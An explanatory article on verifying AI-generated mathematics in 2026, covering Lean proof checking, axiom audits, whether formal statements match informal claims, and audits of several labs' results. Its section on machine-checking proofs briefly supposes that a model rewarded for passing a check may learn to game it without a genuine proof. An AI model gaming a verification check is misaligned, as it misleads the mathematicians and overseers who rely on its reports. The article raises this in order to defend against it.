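# Checking AI-generated mathematics, and how benchmarks shape what AI research produces

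## What an AI-generated mathematical result is and how mathematics checks proofs

An AI-generated mathematical result is a theorem, proof, counterexample, definition or conjecture that an AI system produced wholly or in large part. The system is usually a large language model, or several working together, given a short instruction. During 2026 these results came to cover some of the best-known open problems in mathematics. According to Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics*, AI systems solved hundreds of long-standing problems between September and late November, leaving mathematicians with thousands of pages of proofs to check.

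Anyone relying on an AI-generated mathematical result needs to check whether its statement means what people think it means, whether the proof is correct, and how much of it is new. Mathematicians developed ways to check these things long before AI, for work written by humans.

### Proofs and referees

A proof is a chain of logical steps that leads from axioms, which are basic assumptions, and earlier theorems to the statement being proved. For example, to prove that the sum of two odd numbers is always even, we can write the numbers as 2a + 1 and 2b + 1, where a and b are whole numbers. Their sum is 2(a + b + 1), which is even because it is twice a whole number. This argument covers every pair of odd numbers, which checking examples could not do because there are infinitely many pairs.

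A research paper does the same over tens or hundreds of pages and leaves out most of the steps. It is written for specialists, who can fill in routine calculations, and it cites earlier results without proving them again. In principle, a doubtful reader can ask for more detail until every step is an application of a rule of logic. Klowden and Tao (2026) argue in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI* that this is why mathematicians have a rare ability to agree on what is valid. When Edward Nelson announced in 2011 that the standard axioms for the whole numbers contradict one another, a claim far outside the mainstream, colleagues pointed out a subtle flaw in the argument and Nelson withdrew the claim.

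In practice few readers ask for that much detail. A journal editor sends a manuscript to one or more experts, the referees, who may take months or years to review it. In the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification*, the mathematician and former journal editor Alex Kontorovich says that referees judge separately whether the mathematics is correct and whether it is interesting. Papers in some fields now routinely pass a hundred pages, and Klowden and Tao write that careful line-by-line checking does not always happen except for the most prominent results. For the rest, experienced readers go by what they call the "smell" of an argument. A good proof has a visible strategy, shows where the difficulty lies and uses methods similar to ones that have worked before. This approach is less careless than it sounds, because although one wrong sign can invalidate a long calculation, somebody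 can usually repair it if the strategy is sound. Still, it leaves many mistakes in the literature, some corrected in print and others known only to insiders.

Acceptance of a proof has therefore always depended partly on trust. No researcher can verify every theorem that new work builds on, so mathematicians rely on people they know and journals they respect. The Simons Foundation calls this dependence a "trust bottleneck".

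AI-written proofs weaken that trust in two ways. First, readers can infer less from how polished a proof looks. Klowden and Tao note that text from a language model can read flawlessly and still contain a blunder on the level of "all odd numbers are prime". Second, the author may not have fully checked the proof. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, set groups of AI agents to work on optimization theory and physical science. Within weeks they had notes, drafts and formal proofs that they estimate would take them months to review in full. They found no major scientific error in what they had checked, so the rest is hard to dismiss. But journals assume that an author has checked a paper before the referee sees it, and nobody had checked all of this work.

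### The forms in which results arrive

How much work a reader faces depends on what the AI system hands over.

The easiest case is an explicit object that anyone can test. Leonhard Euler conjectured in the eighteenth century that it takes at least five positive fifth powers to add up to another fifth power. In 1966 Leon Lander and Thomas Parkin found by computer that

27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵,

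and a pocket calculator settles the matter. How the machine came upon the numbers makes no difference. Most constructions in current research are not like this. A language model has found a "complex structure" on the six-dimensional sphere, an object that, according to Quanta Magazine, had eluded mathematicians since 1947. It is a way of labelling every part of the sphere with complex numbers so that the labels fit together wherever the parts overlap. Somebody has to prove that they do fit, and that proof needs the same checking as any other.

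When a proof is written informally, in ordinary prose and formulas, the reader has to check nearly everything, including whether each step follows, whether the cases cover all possibilities, whether a cited theorem says what the argument needs, and whether the argument proves the theorem stated at the start.

A formal proof is computer code that another program can check step by step. Some results now come only in this form. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* describes the November 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which was released as 17 million lines of code instead of a conventional paper. The program checks the steps, but people still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the headline claim and work out why the argument succeeds.

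New definitions and conjectures are harder to assess because there is no proof to verify. A definition is neither true nor false, but mathematicians can ask whether any object satisfies it, whether it duplicates an older one, and whether it helps anybody prove something. They can test a conjecture on known cases and search for counterexamples, but surviving these tests is only evidence for the conjecture and does not prove it.

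Many releases mix these forms. One release may contain several manuscripts but a formal proof of only one of their theorems, so the claims in its announcement may have been checked in different ways.

### How Lean works

A proof assistant is a program in which people or AI systems write definitions, statements and proofs as code, and which checks every logical step. Most AI-generated formal mathematics uses Lean, which Leonardo de Moura began at Microsoft Research in 2013. Formalization means putting a statement or a proof into such a language; when an AI system does the work, mathematicians speak of autoformalization. Here is a complete theorem in Lean:

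```
theorem one_add_one : 1 + 1 = 2 := by
  rfl
```

The first line gives the theorem's name and, after the colon, its statement. The proof follows the sign `:=` and is a single instruction, `rfl` (short for "reflexivity"), which tells the proof checker to work out both sides and confirm that they are the same. A research theorem has the same layout, but its statement is longer and its proof may run to thousands of lines and use thousands of other theorems.

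Instructions such as `rfl` are small programs called tactics. A tactic searches for an argument and writes it out in full in Lean's logical language, and the kernel then accepts or rejects it. *Type Checking in Lean 4* defines the kernel as a program with the minimum machinery needed to build and check expressions in that language. A mistake in a tactic does no harm as long as the kernel catches the faulty argument, so users can concentrate their trust on this small piece of code. The kernel's small size also lets other programmers write their own kernels and compare results, which the Lean manual describes as part of the project's original goal.

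Almost everyone who writes proofs in Lean builds on Mathlib, its shared library of definitions and theorems that human experts have reviewed, from basic algebra upward. The Lean community's *Mathlib statistics* lists 107,386 definitions, 220,675 theorems and 588 contributors. A formal proof that uses Mathlib's definition of a prime number, for example, relies on a definition that many people have already used and inspected. Readers also have to inspect any new definitions that a proof introduces.

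Proofs in Lean rest on axioms, which Lean accepts without proof. Ordinary mathematics in Lean uses three: that two statements which imply each other count as equal, that one can choose a member from any non-empty collection, and that objects become equal when grouped together under a relation. Users can add other axioms, but Lean cannot check whether they are sensible. The *Axioms* chapter of the Lean manual gives a two-line example that derives 2 = 5 from a false axiom.

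There is an even shorter way to the same absurdity:

```
theorem two_eq_five : 2 = 5 := by
  sorry
```

The word `sorry` stands in for a missing proof. Lean accepts a file that contains it, but gives a warning. A team can therefore set out the plan of a long proof and fill the gaps one by one. However, a gap is easy to miss when it is in a result that the main theorem relies on. If theorem A uses theorem B, and B ends in `sorry`, the editor still shows its marks of approval beside A, according to the Lean manual. The command `#print axioms` reveals the gap because it lists every unproved assumption on which a theorem depends, directly or indirectly, and a `sorry` appears there as `sorryAx`. This listing is called an axiom audit. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* reports a proof with only the three standard axioms and no `sorry`, which is the outcome a reader should look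 for.

According to the same Lean manual, Lean can establish that a statement has a proof, but not that it is the statement somebody intended. Lean also does not show whether a result is worth proving. Kontorovich remarks that it will certify even a trivial statement such as 17 + 18 = 35.

Until recently, mathematicians rarely formalized proofs because it took so much time. In March 2026, Klowden and Tao estimated that formalizing a proof takes five to ten times as long as writing it conventionally. In August, Anthropic's model Claude took about eleven days to formalize the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which draws on a large part of modern number theory.

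### Earlier proofs that needed a computer

Long before language models existed, mathematicians had encountered proofs they could not read in full. The four-colour theorem says that any flat map can be coloured with four colours so that no two neighbouring regions share a colour. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 by reducing all maps to nearly two thousand configurations and checking them by computer. Many mathematicians disliked the proof because no person could check it by hand. In 2005, Georges Gonthier completed a formal version in the proof assistant Coq, now named Rocq.

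The Kepler conjecture is that no arrangement of equal balls fills space more densely than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998 that consisted of about 300 pages and a large body of computer calculation. Twelve referees worked on it for years and reported that they were 99 per cent certain the proof was correct, but could not certify the calculations. The paper appeared in 2005. Hales wanted the whole proof verified and led a project that finished a complete formal proof in 2014. This is perhaps the clearest case of a proof assistant checking a proof that referees could not fully check.

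The proof checked in the Liquid Tensor Experiment was short enough to read, but its author, the Fields Medal winner Peter Scholze, was not fully sure of the argument. He also suspected that few others had gone through its details, so in December 2020 he asked Lean users to check the theorem, which came from joint work with Dustin Clausen. Volunteers had checked the hardest part by the middle of 2021 and finished the whole proof in July 2022.

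### Two results from December 2026

The smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture concerns S⁴, the four-dimensional counterpart of the surface of a ball. Two spaces are topologically the same if some one-to-one correspondence between them is continuous in both directions. They are smoothly the same if some such correspondence also has derivatives of every order in both directions. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) illustrates the difference with y = x³, a smooth map of the line to itself whose inverse, the cube root, has no finite derivative at zero. One such failure doesn't show that two spaces are smoothly different, because another map may work, as the map that leaves every point where it is does here. The conjecture held that every smooth space topologically the same as S⁴ is also smoothly the same. Refuting it requires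 a smooth space that is topologically the same as S⁴ and a proof that no correspondence between the two is smooth in both directions.

OpenAI presented such a disproof, produced by an internal model, in six manuscripts dated 4 December and a Lean proof. The lead manuscript tries to distinguish the new space from S⁴ using an invariant, a quantity that must agree whenever two spaces are smoothly the same. This invariant comes from Khovanov homology. The Lean proof instead counts solutions to the monopole equations, which come from physics. Its theorem is the plain negation of the conjecture, in a form that OpenAI adapted from a statement already in Mathlib, according to Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed smooth 4D Poincaré disproof* (2026). According to GeekRadar, a public build report records that Lean accepted the proof with the standard axioms and no `sorry`; Go Check Yourself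 had not yet rerun it on 5 December. The manuscripts also argue that infinitely many such "exotic" spheres exist. The Lean theorem does not cover that claim, so checking it depends on specialists reading the papers, which they had only begun to do, according to UA.News' *OpenAI заявила про спростування гладкої гіпотези Пуанкаре*.

The Cohen–Lenstra conjecture is about the failure of unique factorization. Ordinary whole numbers break into primes in only one way. In larger number systems this can go wrong: if one admits √−5, then 6 equals both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5). For each such system a finite group, the class group, measures how badly it goes wrong. In 1984 Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra predicted how these groups behave on average. Take the imaginary quadratic fields, the systems one gets by adding the square root of a negative number to the fractions, and sort them by the size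 of their discriminant D, a whole number attached to each. Write Cl(D)[5] for the elements of the class group that return to the identity when multiplied by themselves five times, and N(X) for the number of fields with |D| < X. The prediction for the prime 5 is

(1 / N(X)) · Σ |Cl(D)[5]| → 2 as X grows,

where the sum runs over the fields with |D| < X. The size of Cl(D)[5] is always 1, 5, 25 or a higher power of 5, so an average of 2 means that in the long run at most a quarter of the fields have any such element besides the identity.

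Harold Davenport and Hans Heilbronn proved the corresponding statement for the prime 3 in 1971. For 5, the best bound on the sum, from work by Kannan Soundararajan in 2000, was of order X^(5/4), while the conjecture requires order X. The Chinese-language 凤凰网's *谷歌隐藏版Gemini 4 攻破菲奖级数论难题！261页论文通过Lean验证* (2026) notes that nobody had shown the average to be bounded. On 2 December Google DeepMind posted a 191-page proof that the average is exactly 2. A team of AI agents named Cogentic, running on an internal version of Gemini 4, produced the proof, guided by the number theorist Carlo Pagano. The result covers only one of the odd primes for which the conjecture makes predictions, a distinction that Radar Digital's *DeepMind claims proof of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026) rightly makes. Google DeepMind reports that it checked the main theorems in Lean with no added axioms. Faisal's *DeepMind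 Says Gemini 4 Agents Proved a 42-Year-Old Maths Conjecture* (2026) reported that Google DeepMind had not posted the code by 5 December, so outsiders could read the papers but could not yet rerun the check or compare the formal statement with the printed one.

### Benchmarks and Goodhart's law

A single result is weak evidence of how often a system succeeds, so developers compare AI systems on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A leaderboard is a public ranking of systems by score or by number of problems solved. Lean Eval, which opened in June 2026 according to Lean FRO's *About*, is both a benchmark and a leaderboard. Its tasks are hard theorems with `sorry` where the proof should be, and Lean publishes the ranking.

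A benchmark is saturated when the best systems all score so high, at 98 or 99 per cent, that the remaining differences are mostly noise and the benchmark can no longer separate them. A different problem is described by Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. For example, if a laboratory's standing depends on how many open problems its model has solved, the laboratory has a reason to look for easy problems, whether or not anyone needs the answers.

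### Results of 2026 by date

- 20 May: OpenAI (2026) announced that its model had disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture in plane geometry.
- 21 May: Google DeepMind published Lean-checked solutions by its agent AlphaProof Nexus to nine of 353 open Erdős problems, as told in The Indian Express' *Google DeepMind claims AI progress*.
- August: OpenAI announced progress on ten research-level problems and supplied Lean proofs, by Lean FRO's chronology.
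- August: an Anthropic model proved that over 66 per cent of the zeros covered by the Riemann hypothesis lie where it predicts, up from about 42 per cent, as Gusev and Bernal Neira recount.
- 17 August: Claude finished its Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, by Anthropic's timeline.
- 7 September: Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, working with Claude and OpenAI's Codex, posted proofs that two systems of fluid equations related to Navier–Stokes can break down, Gusev and Bernal Neira report.
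- 8 September: OpenAI announced a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down under a smooth outside force, also in Gusev and Bernal Neira's account.
- 6 October: OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model.
- 20 November: Alpöge, by then at Anthropic, released the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with Claude, as International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) relates.
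- 2 December: Google DeepMind posted its proof of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture for the prime 5.
- 4 December: OpenAI dated its disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture.

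## Checking that the formal statement matches the claim

A correct proof in Lean can still establish the wrong theorem, because Lean does not check whether the formal statement is the one its author intended. Readers have to check statement fidelity themselves, that is, whether the formal statement, with all its definitions, means the same thing as the informal claim.

### How a valid proof can prove the wrong thing

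Fermat's Last Theorem is that no positive whole numbers x, y and z satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ when n is 3 or more. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the number theorist Kevin Buzzard gives a Lean version with a mistake in it. With the letters changed, it runs:

```
def FermatClaim : Prop :=
  ∀ x y z n : ℕ, 3 ≤ n → x^n + y^n ≠ z^n
```

Here ∀ means "for all", ℕ means the natural numbers, and the arrow means "implies". Lean accepts this as a well-formed statement, but it is false. In Lean, ℕ includes 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Adding the conditions 0 < x and 0 < y makes the statement true.

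Someone would soon notice this mistake, because every attempt to prove the false statement would fail. A statement that is too weak is harder to catch, because it is true and can be proved. *LeanReviewBench* (Qiu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from a Lean project on statistical learning. The theorem was about a sequence of random gains, each of which averages zero given what has happened so far, as in a fair game. Because the rounds were misnumbered, the code also required players to know each gain before its round began. A gain that players already know and that averages zero must be zero, so until a developer corrected the condition, the theorem covered only games in which nobody wins or loses anything.

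A successful proof is good evidence that a formal statement is not too strong, but no evidence that it is strong enough to match the intended claim.

### Three layers and six mismatches

Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, divide verification into three layers:

- valid derivation, where the kernel confirms that every step follows;
- a faithful statement, which takes a reader who knows both the mathematics and Lean;
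- significance, meaning whether the result is new and matters, which mathematicians settle among themselves over time.

They point out that a referee who read a proof line by line also checked the statement in passing, because nobody can follow an argument without understanding the objects in it. Once a kernel checks the steps, nobody has to read the proof that way, so the statement goes unchecked unless somebody sets out to check it.

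They also list six ways in which a formal statement can come apart from the claim. Here is each with a simple example.

| Mismatch | Example |
|---|---|
| Quantifiers in the wrong order | The claim is that one key opens every lock. The code has only that every lock has a key. |
| A reformulated target | The code is about positive fractions with Xⁿ + Yⁿ = 1, instead of whole numbers with xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ. The two versions are equivalent, but somebody has to show it. |
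| A home-made definition | A file defines "prime number" for itself and lets 1 count as prime. |
| A restricted domain | A version of Fermat's Last Theorem covers only exponents divisible by 3. |
| A condition met by the wrong object | A paper is about the symmetries of a certain crystal. The code builds a group from a formula and proves the theorem for that group, without showing that it is the crystal's. |
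| A misleading encoding | A file on the difficulty of factoring writes the number N as N tally marks. Factoring then looks easy, because trial division takes few steps compared with the length of the input. |

Careful human projects run into these problems too. In the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, Thomas Hales's team worked with balls packed inside a finite container, allowing an error term that becomes negligible as the container grows, instead of formalizing density as a limit over all of space. Hales said so openly, but a reader still has to check that the traditional statement follows. Kallel and El Louadi also cite a 2017 note by N. Scharf on the order of the quantifiers. Hales had shown that the density inside a container of radius r is at most π/√18 + c/r, where the constant c may differ from one packing to another, but the intended statement has a single c for all packings.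 Kepler's conjecture follows either way, because c/r shrinks to zero for each packing as r grows.

Kallel and El Louadi have not tried their list on a large collection of statements. Qiu and colleagues, who use different categories, give some idea of which errors a reviewer is likely to find. They gathered 197 formal statements from 18 Lean projects and judged that 110 did not match their sources. Of these, 48 had errors in the conditions under which the theorem applies, 30 in a formula or numerical bound, and only eight in the quantifiers. Because the team searched project histories for corrections, 110 out of 197 is not an error rate for Lean projects in general. The categories are also provisional, and an AI model assigned most of the labels, but the counts suggest checking a theorem's conditions first.

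### The ten results of August 2026

On 1 August 2026 OpenAI released solutions to, or substantial progress on, ten long-standing problems. They include problems in sphere packing, error-correcting codes and quantum games, as well as the closest vector problem, which matters for cryptography meant to withstand quantum computers. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, an internal version of its model Astra found the arguments. People then prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model formalized each argument in Lean. OpenAI takes responsibility for the correctness of the results.

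The Lean code has no `sorry`, uses only the three standard axioms and comes with settings for an independent checker. OpenAI also put the statements into separate small files, so a reader who trusts the kernel can skip the proofs. Kallel and El Louadi measured 21,581,745 bytes of proofs and 56,901 bytes of statements, which means a person has to read about a quarter of one per cent of the code.

That small part is dense, however. The 38 theorem statements rely on 218 local definitions, which the statement files introduce themselves instead of taking from Mathlib. The statement on multicolour Ramsey numbers, a problem about unavoidable patterns in coloured networks, needs only three, while the one on spherical codes has 60 and the one on the closest vector problem has 40. Those 40 include the file's own model of a computer and its own version of NP, the class of problems whose solutions a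 computer can check quickly. The meaning of a theorem that a problem is hard depends on these definitions.

This is why even a short file can need a rare expert to check it. The file for one of the ten results, a counterexample to Connes's rigidity conjecture, is 223 lines long, and a suitable reader could read it in an afternoon. But it has 22 local definitions, and the reader has to compare each with the standard notion and then decide whether together they express what Connes conjectured. That takes a specialist in operator algebras who is also fluent in Lean and willing to spend days checking another organization's claim.

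The figure of 218 is a rough guide to the work involved, because a trivial abbreviation counts as much as a definition of NP, and notions already in Mathlib count as much as those it lacks. The review status in OpenAI's own project file, "agent-reviewed", is more telling. Kallel and El Louadi take this to mean that no human expert checked the statements, though they acknowledge that it shows only what OpenAI recorded.

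### The dispute over Connes's conjecture

A group is a collection of operations that can be combined and undone, such as the rotations of a square. Every group G has a group von Neumann algebra L(G), an algebra of operators built from how the group's operations combine. This construction can lose information. For example, the four rotations of a square and the four ways of flipping or not flipping two light switches form different groups, because it takes four quarter turns to bring the square back to its starting position, while doing any operation on the switches twice brings them back to theirs. Yet both groups yield the same algebra, the functions on a set of four points.

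In 1982 Alain Connes published the conjecture that the algebra built from a countable group determines the group, provided the group has two properties. According to Weisstein in *Connes's Rigidity Conjecture*, the group must be ICC ("infinite conjugacy classes"), meaning that it is infinite and that, for every element g except the identity, hgh⁻¹ takes infinitely many values as h runs over the group. It must also have Kazhdan's property (T). Roughly, whenever such a group acts on a space by length-preserving transformations and nearly fixes some vector, it exactly fixes some non-zero vector. OpenAI's result is an infinite family of different groups that have both properties and the same algebra.

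Within a day, a critique appeared whose author claimed to have traced the whole Lean development and found that the groups were not ICC. According to Kallel and El Louadi, a mathematician at OpenAI rebutted the critique in public, and commentators found an apparent error in its group theory. Commentators also questioned the critique's origin, since the text looked machine-generated and the author's institution seemed to exist only as a website. Some participants asked language models which side was right. Kallel and El Louadi took no side on the mathematics. On 28 August, four weeks after the release, they could find no public record of a qualified specialist who had read the 223 lines and explained what they meant.

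The Lean proof answers the objection better than this history suggests. Kallel and El Louadi confirm that the formal statement includes the ICC condition and defines it in the standard way. They describe the dispute as one over whether certain lemmas apply to the groups OpenAI constructed, and they class it as a condition met by the wrong object. But whether a lemma applies is part of the derivation, which the kernel had checked. The theorem also requires only that some groups with all the required properties exist. To overturn the result, a critic would have to find a fault in a definition or in Lean itself.

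So human readers still had to check the definitions, and one of these raises a fair question. Lean sorts its objects into levels called universes, and OpenAI's file tests property (T) only on spaces in the same universe as the group. Kallel and El Louadi ask whether this leaves anything out. It does not for countable groups. The test needs at most countably many nearly fixed vectors, and applying every element of the group to them still gives only countably many. These span a subspace that can be described with countably many coordinates, and every universe contains a copy of every such space. Any vector in the subspace that the group fixes is also fixed in the full space. The argument is short, but only someone who knows both property (T) and Lean's universes would think to make it.

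*ICC property (T) groups without W\*-superrigidity* (Zhou, 2026) gives a second counterexample to the conjecture, using two explicit groups. GPT-5.6 Sol and other AI tools found most of the construction under Zhou's guidance, and Zhou had a draft by 27 July, before OpenAI's announcement. Both counterexamples use the loss of information seen with the square and the switches. Each group combines a commutative group D with a second group H that acts on it. The algebra depends on D only through an associated space with probabilities on it, and on how H moves the points of that space. OpenAI kept H and changed D, so that one group has elements of order four and another has none. Zhou kept D and H and changed how H acts on D.

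Kallel and El Louadi counted at least three independent counterexamples, but treated them mainly as more machine output for somebody to judge. Zhou's counterexample deserves more weight, because Zhou reorganized and checked the argument and takes responsibility for it.

Connes's 1982 rigidity conjecture is therefore false, and this no longer depends on OpenAI's work alone. Weisstein's reference entry lists it as disproved and credits OpenAI. The stronger result, that infinitely many different groups can share one algebra, has a Lean proof and one favourable human assessment, but had not been independently reproduced by 10 September. Neither construction settles a narrower version of the conjecture, which Cyril Houdayer formulated in 2023 for "higher-rank lattices", the highly structured groups where Connes first got the idea.

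### What the human audit found

*A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) compiles 18 assessments of the ten results, each of which has its own chapter in OpenAI's manuscript. It reports that no confirmed substantive error remains in a main result. Every chapter had at least one assessment, but the chapters on Connes's conjecture, quantum games and Ramsey numbers had only one each.

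The only serious accusation of error was a mistake in the reviewing. In an early report on the chapter about quantum games, the reviewers claimed that a key inequality pointed the wrong way. The inequality concerned the probability of failure, which the manuscript marked with a bar over a symbol. Software that extracted text from the PDF had dropped the bar, so the symbol appeared to mean the probability of success. The reviewers withdrew the objection once they looked at the typeset page.

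Reviewers were least satisfied with the chapter on Ehrhart's volume conjecture, which is about how large a convex body can be if its centre of mass is its only interior point with whole-number coordinates. One reviewer asked for minor revisions, and another asked for major ones because several steps in the analysis were too compressed to check. Neither found an error. The Lean proof of the same result contains no gaps, so if its formal statement matches the claim, the theorem holds even though the written argument needs work.

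Later research supports some of the results in a different way. OpenAI had shown that the closest vector problem is hard to approximate within a factor of n^(1/400), where n measures the size of the problem. Z. Song then raised the exponent to any value below 1/8. If the two papers define the problem the same way and make the same assumptions, Song's theorem implies OpenAI's.

The audit has weaknesses, and its authors state most of them. The authors organized the reviews, wrote some of them, and used AI to help prepare the article. The 18 documents do not represent 18 independent reviewers, and they vary in depth. Only some compare the printed theorems with the Lean statements, so the audit gives more assurance about the manuscripts than about whether the Lean statements match the theorems.

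### Lean coverage of the October release

OpenAI's October release was far larger, with 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results. The first thing to check about a Lean file in this release is which theorem it contains. Buzzard's post on Xena counts 290 theorems with Lean code, and for around 38 of them (13 per cent) the code does not even state the paper's main theorem. One manuscript claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, in full generality. Its Lean code instead proves the paper's Corollary 5.4, which Buzzard calls impressive in itself.

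OpenAI never claimed that the code covered every main theorem, and Buzzard's impression is that it published while some formalizations were still incomplete. It also documented at least one smaller difference. A manuscript about hyperbolic groups requires a certain geometric object to be two-dimensional, but the Lean statement omits this requirement. Qiu and colleagues found that OpenAI had acknowledged the omission in its notes on the file.

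Published figures for how much of the release has Lean code vary, partly because the release kept changing. On 8 October, Actu Alt Plus' *OpenAI et les maths* (2026) reported that 162 of 722 manuscripts, or 22 per cent, had been checked in Lean. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reported that OpenAI had said it would add formalizations as they became available. By 12 November, Buzzard put the share of papers with some Lean code at around 45 per cent, or about 325 papers.

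The share also depends on what is counted. Buzzard's 290 theorems would be 40 per cent of 722 if each belonged to a different paper, and leaving out the 38 that do not cover the main theorem would lower the share to 35 per cent. OpenAI's records are also inconsistent. Xie (2026), in *What the Machine Invented*, found several results that the documentation lists as formalized but the catalogue omits. A later date, a different unit or a different list could each explain the difference between 45 and 42 per cent, which is only about 22 papers. None of these figures is the share of papers whose main theorem someone has matched to its Lean statement.

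For the best-known problems, Xie's survey comes closer to that. It covers 38 families and marks 19 as having a Lean proof of the headline result. In 17 of those 19, the formal statement appeared faithful. Of the other two, the survey examined only a special case of one and did not assess the statement for the other. AI systems did the initial reading and Xie did not run the code, so these findings are leads for a human reviewer to follow up.

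### Statements that rest on thousands of lines

Some theorems are hard to check because even their statements are enormous. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, much as primes are the building blocks of whole numbers. Their classification is a list of several infinite families and 26 exceptional "sporadic" groups, with a proof that the list is complete. The company Axiom announced a formal proof in 2026. According to Buzzard, the file containing the statement depends on more than 250,000 lines of Tau Ceti, an AI-generated library. About 5,600 of those lines contain the definitions that determine what the statement means, including definitions of sporadic groups, most of which are not in Mathlib. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked these definitions carefully.

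Buzzard considers the proof's existence by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. The proof is good evidence that no group is missing from the list, but much weaker evidence that the list contains no extra groups. If a faulty definition had replaced one sporadic group with something else, the real group would be missing, so the claim that every finite simple group is on the list would be false and no proof of it could pass. But if a faulty definition admitted too many groups, the same claim would become easier to prove.

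The Hodge conjecture is an unsolved problem in geometry, so there is no proof that could serve as evidence that a formal statement matches it. In November, a proposed Lean statement of the conjecture relied on over 10,000 lines of new code because Mathlib did not yet have the necessary concepts.

### Whether a machine can check the match

Kallel and El Louadi argue that no machine can ever check whether a formal statement is faithful to an informal question. They adapt James Fetzer's 1988 argument that a proof about a computer program cannot establish how a physical machine will behave. A machine can compare a formal statement S with an informal question Q only if someone first writes a formal version of Q, S′. Someone must then check whether S′ is faithful to Q, which is the same problem again. However many times this step is repeated, a person must eventually judge whether some piece of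 code means what mathematicians mean.

The argument is sound, but it does not show that the final judgement must stay as hard as it is now, or that a machine cannot expose a wrong judgement. There are several ways to make the judgement easier.

One safeguard is to use Mathlib's definitions wherever they exist, as Kallel and El Louadi recommend. People have already inspected those definitions, and each new theorem that uses them tests them again. The Lean Eval benchmark favours problems that can be stated mostly in Mathlib's terms, with perhaps a page of additional setup, and its maintainers promise to review each new problem carefully. Using standard definitions leaves fewer places to look for errors, but a statement can still combine them wrongly, as Buzzard's faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem does using only standard definitions.

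Another check is to prove facts that should follow from the formal definition or statement. Mathematicians know that every finite group has property (T) and that the integers under addition do not. If a Lean file contains its own definition of property (T), its author can try to prove both facts, and many wrong definitions would fail one test or the other. The same method catches theorems that are too weak, which proving the theorem itself cannot do. Fermat proved the n = 4 case of his Last Theorem. A formal version that covered only exponents divisible by 3 would have a valid proof, but the n = 4 case would not follow directly from it, and trying to derive that case would reveal the gap. When a claim has a known equivalent, proving the equivalence in Lean is an even stronger test.

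Two teams can also formalize the same claim without consulting each other, and Lean can then check a proof that their versions are equivalent. Fetzer's point still applies, because both versions could be wrong, but they would have to be wrong in the same way. Two language models trained on the same textbooks are less independent than two teams of specialists, since they may share a misreading. A related safeguard is to prove a formal statement that somebody else wrote. Google DeepMind's Formal Conjectures repository, to which the Hodge statement was a proposed addition, makes this possible by collecting formal statements of conjectures.

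Software can also reduce the reading. The system in *PaperFormalizer* (2026) links every condition in a Lean theorem to the sentence in the paper that it formalizes, and marks conditions the paper does not state. An author can then confirm the statement one assumption at a time without reading the Lean proof. This works best when a human author knows what the theorem was supposed to say, which is not always the case when an AI system wrote the paper. Language models can also compare the formal and informal statements, but the best one Qiu and colleagues tested was right only 83 per cent of the time.

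For the classification of finite simple groups, these methods would replace much of the reading with specific tests. The smallest sporadic group, M₁₁, has 7,920 elements. If Lean proves that the group defined as M₁₁ is simple and has 7,920 elements, the definition is correct, because there is only one simple group of that size. A person still has to check that 7,920 is the right number, but they can look it up in a reference book on finite groups.

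## Checking a formal proof by machine

Once a reader is satisfied that a formal statement means the right thing, someone still has to confirm that the code proves it. Computers can do nearly all of this, but a person has to choose which programs to run and in what order, because a Lean file can look finished without containing a proof.

How much checking a proof needs depends on where it came from. The Lean manual distinguishes honest proofs, whose authors may make mistakes but want a valid proof, from malicious ones, whose code misleads the user or exploits a bug. For everyday honest work, the blue double check marks beside a theorem in the editor are enough. The manual classes all unreviewed AI-generated code as malicious, which is a precaution and not a judgment about any particular system. A model that developers reward for passing a check may learn to pass it without a proof, and a reader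 can't tell in advance whether that has happened.

The full procedure has six steps.

| Step | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| 1. Isolate the code | Damage to the reader's computer, or tampering with the other checks |
| 2. Compile it | Missing files and steps that Lean rejects |
| 3. Audit the axioms | Gaps left with `sorry`, and extra assumptions declared as axioms |
| 4. Compare the theorem with a separately written statement | A proof of something else |
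| 5. Export the proof | Tricks that need the author's code to run beside the checker |
| 6. Re-check the export with independent checkers | An error in one particular kernel |

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge released on 20 November 2026 went through all six.

### What Alpöge released

The Riemann hypothesis is about the zeta function, which for a complex number s with real part above 1 is the infinite sum

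ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

The function has a standard extension to every other complex number except 1. The extension equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all its other zeros have real part 1/2. Their positions control how evenly the prime numbers are spread.

Alpöge announced the proof in a four-page note, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The proof itself was Lean code, which Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) puts at 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files.

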